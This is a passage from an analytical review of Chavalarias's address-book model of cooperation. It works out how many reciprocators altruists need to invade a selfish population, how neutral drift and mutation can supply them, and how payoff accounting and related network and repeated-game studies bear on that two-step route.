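A cooperator's partner cooperates with probability m + (1 − m)γ, and a defector's partner with probability (1 − m)γ. The difference is m, whatever γ is, so even the first cooperators benefit from it. In Chavalarias's game, c is p and b is 1 − p, so at p = 0.3 the condition holds only if m is above 0.43.

With address books, by contrast, assortment has to build up. An altruist can return to another altruist only after finding one, which takes longer when altruists are rarer. With a single altruist there is no assortment, and the model gives the same result as random matching.

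Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, studied groups in which each cooperator gives up some fitness to produce a benefit that all members share equally. They separated what an agent gains from its own act from what it gains from the acts of others. If a cooperator's own share of the benefit is less than the fitness it gives up, cooperation spreads only when cooperators have more cooperation around them, on average, than defectors do. In randomly formed groups, both types have the same surroundings on average, so cooperators do worse than defectors.

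In Fletcher and Doebeli's groups everyone has the same number of partners, so it makes no difference whether one counts cooperative partners or takes their proportion. The two measures can favour different agents in the address-book model, where the number of interactions varies. With 10% altruists, no reciprocators and e = p = 0.3, an altruist receives about 1.3 acts of cooperation per period and a selfish agent 0.7. But the altruist has 7.7 interactions, mostly with returning cheats, and the selfish agent has 1.4, so only 17% of the altruist's partners cooperate, compared with 52% of the selfish agent's. Altruists can still do better than selfish agents because success is the sum of payoffs.

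In other two-type models where agents can change partners, cooperators can also persist once they are common but cannot spread when they are rare. Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak, in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, let cooperators and defectors form and drop links at different rates. When links change much faster than strategies, and links between cooperators last long enough, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a *coordination game*, in which each type does best where it is already common. In their example, with b = 1 and c = 0.5, links between two cooperators broke at a rate of 0.1 and mixed links at 0.8, but cooperators still needed a starting share of about 35% to spread.

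Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2010), in *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Dynamical Networks*, kept the number of links constant by replacing each broken link with a new one to a random partner. They too found a critical share of cooperators below which defectors take over. This share falls when links between cooperators and defectors break more easily. Surprisingly, it also falls when links between two defectors break more easily, even though this frees defectors to look for new cooperators to exploit. *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (2026) reports that cooperation requires a critical initial mass of cooperators even though the network favours links between similar agents.

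Assortment by visible similarity also has limits. In *Phenotypic Assortment and the Evolution of Cooperation in Finite Periodic Phenotype Spaces* (2026), agents give more help to those who resemble them. As they become less selective, the benefit-to-cost ratio required for cooperation grows without bound. If new traits appear too rarely, agents also vary too little for resemblance to guide whom they help. In a related model, *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* (2026), very rare strategy changes lower the required ratio but leave it above 1, so some assortment is still necessary.

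Doncaster, Jackson and Watson (2013), in *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions*, dispute that the requirement is general. They argue that costly altruism can evolve with hardly any assortment in environments that pit defectors against each other. The nearest equivalent in Chavalarias's game would be a negative p, so that two defectors do worse than a cheated cooperator. A lone altruist's payoff of 0 would then exceed the selfish agents' 2p. But such a game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and Chavalarias's theorem does not cover it.

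In the prisoner's dilemma, the first altruists need a partner who cooperates with them, but that partner need not be an altruist. Fletcher and Doebeli stress that an altruist's success depends on the cooperative acts it receives, whatever type of agent performs them. They argue that even suicidal help could in theory evolve without similar individuals ever helping each other. A reciprocator can provide the needed cooperation by returning to an altruist and cooperating, even if there is only one altruist.

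## How many reciprocators altruists need

Chavalarias wrote that altruists can invade a selfish population once it contains enough reciprocators, but did not say how many. The *entry threshold* is the share of reciprocators above which the first few altruists earn more than selfish agents. The values below come from solving the payoff formulas for this threshold. When agents live long, it is around one agent in a hundred, but only if popularity does not reduce the altruist's payoff.

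### The condition for entry

In a population of selfish agents with a share δ of reciprocators, selfish agents and reciprocators each earn 2p per period in the limit as the share of altruists, γ, goes to zero.

An altruist earns something only when it deals with a reciprocator, which can happen in two ways. It can move first, either to a reciprocator it already knows or to a stranger who happens to be one. Or a reciprocator who met it earlier can come back and cooperate. Altruists gain on selfish agents if

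(1 − e)r[θδ/(1 − θ) + δ/(1 − (1 − δ)θ)] + erδ > 2p

The first term in the square brackets is the income from returning reciprocators. The second term, together with erδ, is the income from the altruist's own first moves. The left side rises steadily with δ, so each setting has a single threshold. For lives of 100 periods (θ = 0.99), the two settings that Chavalarias simulated give these values:

| | e = 0.3, p = 0.3 | e = 0.7, p = 0.25 |
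|---|---|---|
| Entry threshold | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Altruist's income there from returning reciprocators | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| From visiting reciprocators it knows | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| From strangers | under 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Selfish agent's income (2p) | 0.60 | 0.50 |

In the first simulation, which had 500 agents, 0.8% would have been four reciprocators. In the second, which had 1,000 agents, 1.6% would have been 16, but the run started with 190. At that starting point, the formulas give an altruist a payoff of 2.46 per period and a selfish agent 0.59. The run therefore shows that altruists spread when the number of reciprocators is far above the threshold, but it does not test where the threshold lies.

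The threshold rises with p, because the altruist must match a higher selfish income while each act of cooperation brings it less. It also rises with e, because reciprocators then return less often. The next table gives the entry threshold for θ = 0.99. Its last column shows the cooperation threshold p/r, above which reciprocators would cooperate with strangers even without altruists.

| | e = 0 | e = 0.3 | e = 0.7 | p/r |
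|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 11% |
| p = 0.2 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 25% |
| p = 0.3 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.1% | 43% |
| p = 0.4 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 3.6% | 67% |

At p = 0.4 and e = 0.7, altruists without reciprocators lose to selfish agents whatever their share of the population. With 4% reciprocators, the first altruists gain. The two-step route looks attractive because the entry threshold is well below p/r, so reciprocators have to drift only a small part of the way to p/r.

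### Why long lives matter

Most of an altruist's income comes from its admirers, the agents who have found it and keep coming back, and their number depends on how long agents live. While altruists are very rare, nearly every selfish agent and reciprocator has an empty address book and tries a random partner each period. In a population of N agents, each finds a given altruist with probability 1/N, so the altruist gains about one admirer per period. A share θ of the admirers survives each period. If the altruist lived forever, the number of admirers would level off at θ + θ² + θ³ + …, which equals θ/(1 − θ). That is 99 admirers at θ = 0.99, nine at θ = 0.9 and one at θ = 0.5.

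Only a share δ of these admirers are reciprocators. At e = 0.3 and p = 0.3, the 99 admirers make about 69 return visits per period. At the entry threshold, reciprocators make only 0.55 of these visits per period, or about one every two periods, and cheats make the rest. So few visits from reciprocators are enough because a selfish agent earns only 0.6 and the altruist loses nothing by serving the cheats.

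When lives are shorter, an altruist has fewer admirers, so it needs a larger share of them to be reciprocators. Halving the average lifespan roughly doubles the threshold.

| Average life | e = 0.3, p = 0.3 | e = 0.7, p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 periods (θ = 0.99) | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 20 periods (θ = 0.95) | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| 10 periods (θ = 0.9) | 8.0% | 14% |
| 5 periods (θ = 0.8) | 16% | 25% |
| 2 periods (θ = 0.5) | 43.4% | 47.4% |
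| Cooperation threshold p/r | 42.9% | 33.3% |

The figures for two-period lives lie above the cooperation threshold, where the formula no longer holds because reciprocators and selfish agents begin to cooperate with strangers. With lives this short, altruists could not gain until reciprocators became numerous enough to cooperate among themselves.

Chavalarias found that cooperation disappears at θ = 0.5 but is present at θ = 0.9, along with lasting mixtures of the three types, and concluded that cooperation is quite robust to changes in life expectancy. This conclusion applies to where populations settle once cooperation has started. Starting cooperation is more sensitive to life expectancy, because a population with lives of ten periods needs about ten times as many reciprocators as one with lives of 100.

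### After the first few altruists

The entry condition applies when altruists are so rare that they do not compete with each other. As their number grows, the same reciprocators have to serve more of them, so each altruist gets fewer friendly visits. The outcome then depends on whether altruists can eventually sustain each other.

At e = 0.3 and p = 0.3, altruists need reciprocators only until their own share reaches about 6%. Above that, they earn more than selfish agents even without reciprocators. Altruists need 0.8% reciprocators to enter and, according to the same payoff formulas, 1.1% to earn more than selfish agents whatever their own share.

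At e = 0.7 and p = 0.25, altruists always depend on reciprocators, and they need more of them as they become more common. With 2% reciprocators, altruists are ahead only until they make up about 0.3% of the population. Staying ahead takes 3% reciprocators when altruists are at 1%, and about 8% when altruists are at 5%. A population that has barely crossed the entry threshold would therefore gain only a few altruists, and almost all agents would keep defecting. Cooperation can become common there only if reciprocators have drifted well past the threshold or increase together with the altruists.

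### Contacts that die

The figure of 99 admirers is too high, because the payoff formulas ignore the deaths of contacts. A link between a reciprocator and an altruist lasts only while both are alive, so it survives each period with probability θ². The average number of admirers is then θ² + θ⁴ + θ⁶ + …, or θ²/(1 − θ²). At θ = 0.99 that is about 49.

An altruist begins life with no admirers. If it survives ten periods, about nine agents know it, and after 100 periods about 63 do. Many altruists die long before they are well known, and the popularity of those that live long is lost when they die.

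Halving the number of admirers nearly doubles the entry threshold. If we also count the deaths of the reciprocators that the altruist itself visits, the threshold is about 1.5% at e = 0.3 and p = 0.3, and about 3.0% at e = 0.7 and p = 0.25. For lives of ten periods, the correction raises the threshold at e = 0.3 and p = 0.3 from 8% to roughly 15%. These values are all still well below the cooperation threshold, so the two-step route keeps its advantage, although the correction makes it longer.

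### Making popularity cost something

The other, more serious weakness is that the low threshold depends on the payoff of 0 for being cheated. At the entry threshold for e = 0.3 and p = 0.3, the formulas imply that an altruist responds to nearly 70 returning cheats in every period at no loss.

Splitting each payoff into parts helps explain why. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by p and raises the partner's by 1 − p. Neither happens when two defectors meet, yet each gets p, so the meeting itself must be worth p to everyone who takes part. An altruist who meets a defector gains p from the meeting and loses p by helping, which leaves a payoff of 0.

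This bonus favours whoever plays most. The size of the effect is easy to work out, although Chavalarias did not do so in either version of the paper. The following is a new calculation with those formulas. Subtract a cost h from every payoff, so that each interaction costs each participant h. Selfish agents have two interactions per period on average, and altruists have those two plus the return visits. With A = (1 − e)θ/(1 − θ) for the number of return visits, and M for the chance that an altruist's first move meets cooperation, the entry condition becomes

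r(M + Aδ) > 2p + hA

With h = 0 this is the original condition in shorter form. At h = p the bonus disappears, so mutual defection is worth the same as no interaction and an altruist loses p to every cheat. Some payoffs are then negative, but the probability of becoming a parent cannot be, so the model also needs a basic income that everyone receives regardless of the game. Because that income is the same for all types, it drops out of the comparison.

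| Cost per interaction (h) | e = 0.3, p = 0.3 | e = 0.7, p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 0.05 | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 14% |
| h = p | 42.9% | 33.8% |
| Cooperation threshold p/r | 42.9% | 33.3% |

At p = 0.3, a cost of 0.01 is one-seventieth of the payoff from mutual cooperation, but it more than doubles the entry threshold in the first setting. At h = p, the threshold is about 43% in the first setting and 34% in the second, almost exactly p/r in both.

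The two thresholds are close because altruists and agents that cooperate first with strangers have nearly the same expected payoff. The agents that come to prefer a rare altruist are a random sample of the population, since selfish agents and reciprocators find it equally often. When one of them returns, the altruist loses p and gains r = 1 − p if the visitor is a reciprocator, so an average return visit is worth δr − p. Cooperating first with a stranger has the same expected value, and both are worthwhile when δ is above p/r. The altruist's few other interactions shift its threshold slightly up or down. With a mild dilemma (p = 0.1) and e = 0.3, the entry threshold is 10.5% and the cooperation threshold is 11.1%, so altruists can enter at a reciprocator share only about 0.6 percentage points lower.

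Taking the deaths of contacts into account hardly changes these results: the thresholds become 43.0% and 34.2%. The altruist then has half as many admirers, but the ratio of cheats to reciprocators among them stays the same.

Some choice-and-refusal simulations measure success by the average payoff per interaction. This gives the same entry threshold as summing payoffs with h = p, because a selfish agent among defectors averages p, and an altruist averages more than p exactly when its payoffs, each reduced by p, add up to more than zero. The two measures differ once altruists profit from the average visit, because only summing multiplies that profit by the number of visits.

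Subtracting p would also change the outcome of the simulation that began with 10% altruists and 10% reciprocators at e = p = 0.3 and ended in full cooperation. At the start, an altruist earned 1.21 per period and a selfish agent 0.90. Subtracting p for each of the altruist's 7.4 interactions and the selfish agent's 1.4 would reduce these payoffs to −1.01 and 0.49, so selection would eliminate the altruists.

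### The same problem on fixed networks

Researchers who study games on fixed networks ran into this problem when they compared networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours with networks that contain a few highly connected players, or *hubs*. In many of these models, hubs strongly promote cooperation because a cooperating hub earns a large total payoff and its neighbours copy it.

Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, tested how much of the advantage of heterogeneous networks comes from playing often. The simulations had 5,000 players with eight neighbours on average, and each player paid a fixed cost for every game. Mutual cooperation was worth 1 and mutual defection 0 before this cost. Where all players had eight neighbours, the cost did not change the level of cooperation. On networks with hubs, the advantage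 began to shrink at a cost of about 0.24 and was gone at a cost of 1. Above 0.24, hubs also earned less than players with few neighbours and began to copy them, which reversed the direction of imitation.

Masuda's networks did not change, and half of the players cooperated at the start. Masuda notes that earlier models in which players make and break links had considered only cases where participating reduces payoffs little, if at all. In the address-book model, participating is profitable, since even two defectors gain from meeting.

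Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009) addressed this problem in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*. Adding a constant β to every payoff adds βk to the total of a player with k neighbours, so players with different numbers of neighbours gain different amounts. In their simulations of a related game, in which mutual defection gives the lowest payoff, adding or subtracting 1 visibly changed the level of cooperation, and networks with hubs no longer outperformed simpler ones. They propose subtracting from each payoff the amount that a player can guarantee itself by playing safe. In the prisoner's dilemma this is the payoff for mutual defection, so the test with h = p applies their rule to address books.

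On networks with hubs, Luthi and colleagues found considerably more cooperation with this rule than with average payoffs, though less than with plain sums. They started with half of the players cooperating, so a cooperating hub had many cooperative neighbours from the outset. The rare altruist in the address-book model fares worse, probably because nearly all its visitors are cheats.

*Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (Ichinose and Sayama, 2014) is a closer parallel. It began with 5,000 defectors on networks with hubs and let cooperators appear by mutation. Cooperators could invade, and often became common, when players summed their payoffs and a cheated cooperator got 0, the same as each player in a pair of defectors. They did much worse when players averaged their payoffs instead. The study then made cooperation costly by having a cheated cooperator lose c while its partner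 gained b, with c always set at b − 1. Cooperation then survived only near b = 1.1, where the benefit is eleven times the cost. In the address-book game, the benefit is about 2.3 times the cost at p = 0.3 and three times at p = 0.25.

The transition between summed and average payoffs is gradual on networks too. Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, mixed the two in varying proportions, and cooperation fell steadily as the weight of the average grew. Cooperators dominated for every temptation to defect between 1 and 2 when payoffs were purely summed, but had practically died out above 1.2 when payoffs were purely averaged. They still held most of the hubs as long as the sum had any weight, so even a small benefit from having many links helped them win these positions.

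### Which accounting fits which situation

Luthi and colleagues give reasons for both summing and averaging payoffs. Summing reflects that some people have more contacts than others, perhaps because they have better social skills or more opportunities. Averaging makes sense if people with many contacts have less time for each, or if every relationship takes resources to maintain. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, prefer sums because averaging makes well-connected players play a different game from everyone else, with smaller gains and losses per encounter. When payoffs are summed, everyone plays the same game, some more often than others.

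In their example, a star-shaped network with one hub, selection favours cooperation in a large population if payoffs are summed and the benefit is more than three times the cost, but never if payoffs are averaged. Setting the payoff for mutual defection to zero, as Maciejewski and colleagues do, avoids rewarding players merely for meeting. They treat it as a harmless convention, but the result of Luthi and colleagues shows that it is not harmless when payoffs are summed on unequal networks. Maciejewski and colleagues also stress that interactions take time, so a hub may be unable to interact with all its neighbours before anyone changes strategy.

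For the address-book model, the main issue is whether an altruist makes a separate sacrifice for each visitor or a single one for all of them. McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2019), in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, distinguish goods this way. Someone who gives every needy person as much blood as possible gives up more as the number of recipients grows. Someone who publishes a scientific method or open-source software does the work once, and each user gets the full benefit.

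The original entry condition, r(M + Aδ) > 2p, applies to the second kind of good. Suppose that a meeting has no value in itself, and that an altruist loses p on its own first move and p once per period for serving all its visitors together. Its payoff is then r(M + Aδ) − 2p, a selfish agent's is zero, and altruists enter at the same 0.8% or 1.6% as before. If the altruist instead loses p for each visitor, the condition is the one with h = p, and the threshold is 43% or 34%. The low threshold therefore fits free software, where a hundred users who give nothing back are no more work for the author than one, provided that the few who do reciprocate give enough in return.

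On fixed networks, the gap between the two kinds of good can be just as large. McAvoy and colleagues considered a "rich club" of six members linked to each other and to a large periphery, whose members are linked only to the club. They used a common imitation rule in which a player compares itself with a single neighbour. When the periphery is very large, a good with a cost per recipient spreads only if the benefit exceeds about 23 times the cost. If the producer pays a single fixed cost, the required ratio approaches zero. They also proved that a network on which one of these goods can spread, given a high enough ratio, can support the other as well. The type of cost changes the size of the threshold, as it does with address books, where both thresholds are below 100% but differ by a factor of twenty or more.

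Chavalarias limited first moves because personal messages take time. Answers take time too, which suggests a cost for each visitor. Visits may also bring benefits, for instance to a blogger who earns money from advertising or enjoys having an audience, and the effective cost h would then lie between 0 and p. The thresholds for h = 0, which are 0.8% and 1.6%, would apply in full only if these benefits covered the whole cost of answering. For help given in person, one case at a time, the threshold near p/r is more plausible.

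The choice of accounting doesn't affect the first step of the scenario, because reciprocators and selfish agents behave alike, and so earn the same, while nobody cooperates. *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) makes the corresponding point for games on networks, where neutral drift is the same whether players sum or average their payoffs. The accounting does change how many reciprocators drift has to produce. In a population of 500 at e = p = 0.3, it would have to produce four if the altruist loses nothing by being popular, about eight if contacts die, and about 215 if the altruist loses p for every visitor.

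## Neutral drift from selfish agents to reciprocators

Selection does not produce those four, eight or 215 reciprocators, so they have to come from drift or from the steady arrival of new mutants. The calculation below suggests that the speed of this process depends mainly on how often new reciprocators appear and hardly at all on population size.

### Why the two types earn the same

Chavalarias proves that, in an infinite population of selfish agents and reciprocators, neither type has an advantage when the share of reciprocators, δ, is below the cooperation threshold p/r, because both types then behave identically.

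Some agents earn more than others in a given period because more visitors happen to find them. This luck does not depend on type, so over time every agent has the same chance of leaving offspring. The theorem assumes that there are no altruists and that agents make no mistakes.

### The odds and the time

Suppose that one reciprocator appears among N agents. Whenever the number of reciprocators changes, it is as likely to rise by one as to fall by one, so its expected value stays at one. The probability that it reaches K before falling to zero is therefore 1/K. A share x of the population is Nx agents, so the mutant's descendants reach that share with probability 1/(Nx).

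Successful trips also take time. Let a generation be the time in which N agents die, which is 100 periods at θ = 0.99. With k reciprocators, chance typically changes their number by about √(2k) per generation, so the time needed to reach k grows in proportion to k. Treating drift as a continuous random process gives an average length for the trips that succeed:

N · (x/2 + x²/6 + x³/12 + …) generations

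This is about Nx/2 for a small share, 0.19N for a third of the population and N for all of it.

Most mutants die out, so a population usually has to wait for one that succeeds. If each newborn in a population of N mutates into a reciprocator with probability u, about Nu such mutants appear per generation, and one in Nx of them succeeds. That makes u/x successful mutants per generation, so the average wait is x/u generations, regardless of population size.

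The table applies this to 1,000 agents at e = 0.7 and p = 0.25, the settings of one of Chavalarias's simulations, with a mutation rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Share to reach | Chance for one mutant | Length of a successful trip | Wait for a successful mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (entry threshold) | 1 in 16 | 8 generations | 160 generations |
| 3.0% (the same, counting deaths of contacts) | 1 in 30 | 15 | 300 |
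| 19% (start of the simulation) | 1 in 190 | 102 | 1,900 |
| 33% (cooperation threshold) | 1 in 333 | 189 | 3,300 |

### Whether large populations are too slow

If reciprocators appear only once, Chavalarias was right to doubt that drift alone would carry them to the cooperation threshold in a large population. Reciprocators that start at 1% of the population have a 3% chance of drifting to a third of it, whatever its size, but getting there takes roughly 180 generations among 1,000 agents and 180,000 among a million.

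The result changes if mutation keeps adding new reciprocators. At a mutation rate of 1 in 10,000, a population of 1,000 gets one new reciprocator every ten generations, and one in 16 of them founds a line that reaches 1.6% of the population. A population of a million gets 100 per generation, but only one in 16,000 would reach 1.6% through its own descendants. The average wait for such a line is 160 generations in both cases. The larger population does not depend on one successful line, however, because the newcomers add up. Their share grows by about 0.01 percentage points per generation and reaches 1.6% after 160 generations, give or take 0.2 points. This increase comes almost entirely from mutation, and drift adds only a little noise.

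For larger shares, x/u somewhat underestimates the time needed, because fewer selfish agents remain to mutate. At this mutation rate, reciprocators take about 4,100 generations to reach a third of a very large population, or 5,500 if they turn back into selfish agents just as often.

The two routes differ in how far reciprocators must drift. Reciprocators need about 20 times as long to reach a third of the population as to reach 1.6%, or about 11 times as long if the entry threshold is 3.0%. These ratios hold in both small and large populations. If altruists lose p for every visitor, the two thresholds nearly coincide and the route through altruists saves almost no time.

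The mutation rate matters more than any of this, and it may be high when "mutation" means people trying new behavior. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) cites experiments in which people explore far more often than in models with rare mutations. If one newcomer in 100 were a reciprocator by mutation, an address-book population would reach the entry threshold within two generations.

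Tkadlec and colleagues simulated a repeated game without partner choice, in which players sometimes adopt a random strategy and otherwise tend to imitate those who earn more. With 100 players and a benefit of cooperation twice its cost, defectors prevailed when one strategy update in 10,000 was random. When one in 100 was random, most players used generous tit-for-tat, which always answers cooperation with cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. When these players are few, they do worse than defectors and selection removes them, but frequent mutation adds new ones until there are enough to profit from each other. For a version with three strategies, Tkadlec and colleagues proved that a large population with very rare mutation spends almost all its time in defection. In the address-book model, selection does not work against reciprocators below the entry threshold, so they eventually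 reach it even when mutation is rare.

### From the threshold to cooperation

Once reciprocators have reached the entry threshold, an altruist has to appear before their number falls back below it. From 16 reciprocators, the number is twice as likely to fall to 8 as to rise to 32. It spends about 66 generations above 16, on average, before reciprocators either die out or take over. If altruists arise by mutation as often as reciprocators do, six or seven altruists would appear in that time. But a few very long excursions account for most of this average, and many crossings of the threshold end before any altruist appears.

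Even an altruist that appears at the right time may achieve little at these settings. Once altruists make up 5% of the population, they need about 8% reciprocators to stay ahead. Waiting for reciprocators to reach 8% takes about 800 generations instead of 160.

Chavalarias did not simulate the drift, and newborns in his runs always had their parent's type. At a mutation rate of 1 in 10,000, reciprocators would need 190,000 periods on average to reach 19%, more than seven times the length of the run that started with that share. They would need only 16,000 periods to reach 1.6%, which would have fitted into a run of that length. He notes that a simulation can prove that cooperation may emerge but not that it cannot, so he used formulas to show that altruists fail on their own. He could have shown that drift can lead to cooperation with a run that started with only selfish agents, allowed mutation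 and ended in cooperation.

In *Emergence of cooperation and selection of interactions*, the first version of the argument, Chavalarias (2002) looked to religion for historical evidence. The Bible set down "an eye for an eye" long before the Gospels called for doing good to one's enemies, and he suggested that this order might reflect the two steps of the model. The order fits, but retaliation was a public rule that people acted on, whereas the model's reciprocators spread by drift because their principle has no visible effect. An eye for an eye is also the half of reciprocity that selfish agents share, since they too answer defection with defection. The drift has to spread the other half, the willingness to answer cooperation with cooperation.

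### Indirect invasion in repeated games

The two-step route is an instance of a general pattern. No strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable, because every strategy has a neutral mutant that behaves identically as long as everyone else follows the original strategy. Neutral mutants can matter if their presence gives a selective advantage to a second mutant that could not have spread before. Van Veelen (2007) called this an *indirect invasion* in *Evolution of Strategies in Repeated Games with Discounting*. *Robustness against indirect invasions* (2012) uses the idea to define a measure of stability that separates strategies whose neutral mutants are harmless from those whose neutral mutants allow other mutants to invade.

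In this game, *suspicious tit-for-tat* is the strategy that can spread by neutral drift among players who always defect. It defects in the first round and then copies its partner's last move, so against these players it defects in every round too. It corresponds to Chavalarias's reciprocator.

García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, pair it with a second mutant that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner. It is easy to work out when this patient starter can spread. Their simulations give 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a defector gets 4 from a cooperator, who gets 0. After every round the game continues with probability w = 0.75, so it lasts four rounds on average. The players then earn the following amounts per round:

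| Player | Against always defect | Against suspicious tit-for-tat | Against the patient starter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 2.31 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 3.25 |
| Patient starter | 0.56 | 2.25 | 3 |

Among pure defectors, the starter earns 0.56 while the defectors earn 1. Against suspicious tit-for-tat, it loses only the first round, because its partner copies its opening move and cooperates from the second round on. The starter comes out ahead once suspicious tit-for-tat makes up more than 26% of the population. In a population of 512, one of the sizes in the simulations, that is 133 players, and the lineage of a single neutral mutant grows to that number with probability 1 in 133. The altruist's threshold is much lower, at 1.6%, because the altruist is popular as a partner, an advantage that doesn't exist when partners are assigned at random.

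*In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) proves that such paths lead out of every equilibrium in this game if continuation is likely enough. A neutral mutant can drift in and create an advantage for a second mutant. Some paths lead towards more cooperation and others towards less. For instance, a population of tit-for-tat players can drift towards unconditional cooperation, which defectors can then exploit. The proof does not show that a population will find these paths, but simulations in *In and Out of Equilibrium* (van Veelen and Garcia, 2010) suggest that they are common enough for a reasonable mutation process to find them.

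To see how populations leave an equilibrium, García and van Veelen represent each strategy as a machine with any number of states. Each state sets the player's move, and the partner's move determines the next state. A mutation adds or deletes a state, changes the move in a state or changes which state follows. The runs begin with everybody defecting, and each player mutates with probability 1 in 10,000 per generation. Since mutants appear constantly, García and van Veelen ignore up to 10% of the population and record a change only when the mix of common strategies shifts. In an indirect invasion, one or more neutral strategies take hold and an advantageous one follows. Indirect invasions made up more than 80% of the moves out of equilibrium in populations above 500, and up to 100% at 1,000.

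Drift is slow in large populations, but strategies have even less chance of spreading against selection there, so neutral steps become the main way for a population to leave its current strategy. The percentage doesn't measure how long a population waits for such a step, and it covers moves in both directions, including those that end cooperation.

Earlier simulations had shown drift among strategies that behave alike, which *Whence tit-for-tat?* (1996) identifies as the key mechanism behind the periods in which tit-for-tat dominated. Reciprocal strategies do not always need exact neutrality to spread. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* shows that a single reciprocal cooperator can be more likely than a neutral mutant to take over a population of defectors, even though it does worse than they do while it is rare.

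### Small costs

Reciprocators are neutral among selfish agents only if both earn exactly the same payoff, so small effects can break neutrality. Reciprocators must respond to what their partners did, while selfish agents can ignore it. If tracking their partners' actions lowers their payoff, reciprocators do slightly worse than selfish agents from the start. *In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) studies such effects by subtracting a penalty from each strategy's payoff based on the number of states in its finite-state machine. Any positive penalty makes always defecting evolutionarily stable. But cooperation still occurred in the simulations when the penalty was small, because conditional strategies were then almost neutral and could still replace defectors by drift.

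The effect of a payoff disadvantage depends on the population size and on the share of the population that reciprocators must reach. If reciprocators earn 1% less than selfish agents, the chance that a single mutant's descendants reach a given share changes as follows.

| Share to reach | Cost | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | None | 1 in 16 | 1 in 160 |
| 1.6% | 1% | 1 in 17 | 1 in 400 |
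| One third | None | 1 in 333 | 1 in 3,333 |
| One third | 1% | 1 in 2,700 | About 1 in 35 million billion |

A cost of 1% has almost no effect on the short drift in the small population but rules out the long drift in the larger one. Van Veelen and García make the same point about repeated games, where a growing population magnifies small departures from neutrality and makes full defection harder to leave.

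Steady mutation does not remove this obstacle. In a very large population, the share of reciprocators settles where mutation adds them as fast as selection removes them. That share is about u/s, where u is the mutation rate and s is the fraction of income they lose by reciprocating. With u = 1 in 10,000 and a loss of 1%, they stay at 1% of the population, short of the 1.6% that altruists need. Reaching 1.6% requires a loss below about 0.6%, and reaching a third of the population requires one below about 0.03%. A large population therefore does hinder the two-step route, but only when reciprocating reduces income, because small populations can then exceed the balance by chance and very large ones cannot.

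### Mistakes and stray altruists

If agents sometimes cooperate by mistake, reciprocators and selfish agents no longer behave alike. In the repeated game, this puts suspicious tit-for-tat at a disadvantage, because it responds to a defector's accidental cooperation by cooperating in the next round, when the defector is defecting again.

Under the rules of the address-book model, mistakes would have the opposite effect. A first mover who accidentally cooperates with a reciprocator gets cooperation back and records the reciprocator's name. If the first mover is a reciprocator, it returns and cooperates. If it is selfish, it defects once to test whether its partner is an altruist. When it finds that the partner is not, it cooperates with this partner from then on, because it gains more that way than from strangers. At e = 0.7 and p = 0.25, the second mover earns 0.25 less from the accidental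 meeting than it would have by cheating, but it gains about 15 return visits, worth 0.75 each, over the roughly 49 periods that both agents survive. If one opening move in 1,000 were such a mistake, reciprocators would earn about 2% more than selfish agents. In a population of 1,000, the descendants of a single reciprocator mutant would then reach a third of the population with probability 1 in 46 instead of 1 in 333.

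Chavalarias discusses mistakes only as a threat to existing cooperation, which he expects to survive if they are not too frequent. The calculation suggests that he overlooked a way mistakes help cooperation start. It depends on selfish agents learning from a lucky accident, and it assumes that the reciprocator makes no mistakes in its later answers.

Stray altruists also break the neutrality, in a direction that depends on how common reciprocators are. An altruist that has met a reciprocator comes back and cooperates, which benefits the reciprocator. But a reciprocator that has met an altruist cooperates with it where a selfish agent would cheat, and so gives up p on each visit. When reciprocators are very rare, each receives a large share of the altruists' visits, and the benefit exceeds the loss. As they become more common, each receives fewer of these visits, and the loss comes to exceed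 the benefit. At e = 0.7 and p = 0.25, the payoff formulas give a turning point of about 1.9% reciprocators. With a single altruist among 1,000 agents, reciprocators earn about 1.3% more than selfish agents when they make up 0.5% of the population, and about 1% less when they make up 10%.

The turning point lies just above the entry threshold of 1.6%, which favours the two-step route. Altruists who arrive too early to survive still help reciprocators reach the share at which later altruists can survive. Past the turning point, stray altruists slow down reciprocators that drift on alone towards a share of one third. If altruists and reciprocators both lose p for every visitor, the turning point falls to about 1% and the entry threshold rises to about 34%, so stray altruists work against reciprocators nearly all the way to the threshold.

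### Answers that nobody triggers

*The Evolution of Reciprocity*, by the biologist Jean-Baptiste André (2010), raises a more basic difficulty. A strategy can prescribe behavior for situations that never arise among players who all use it. André calls these prescriptions *silent*. Selection can't act on them because nobody carries them out. Two strategies that differ only in silent prescriptions are *twins*, and which twin does better depends entirely on the rare deviants who bring such situations about.

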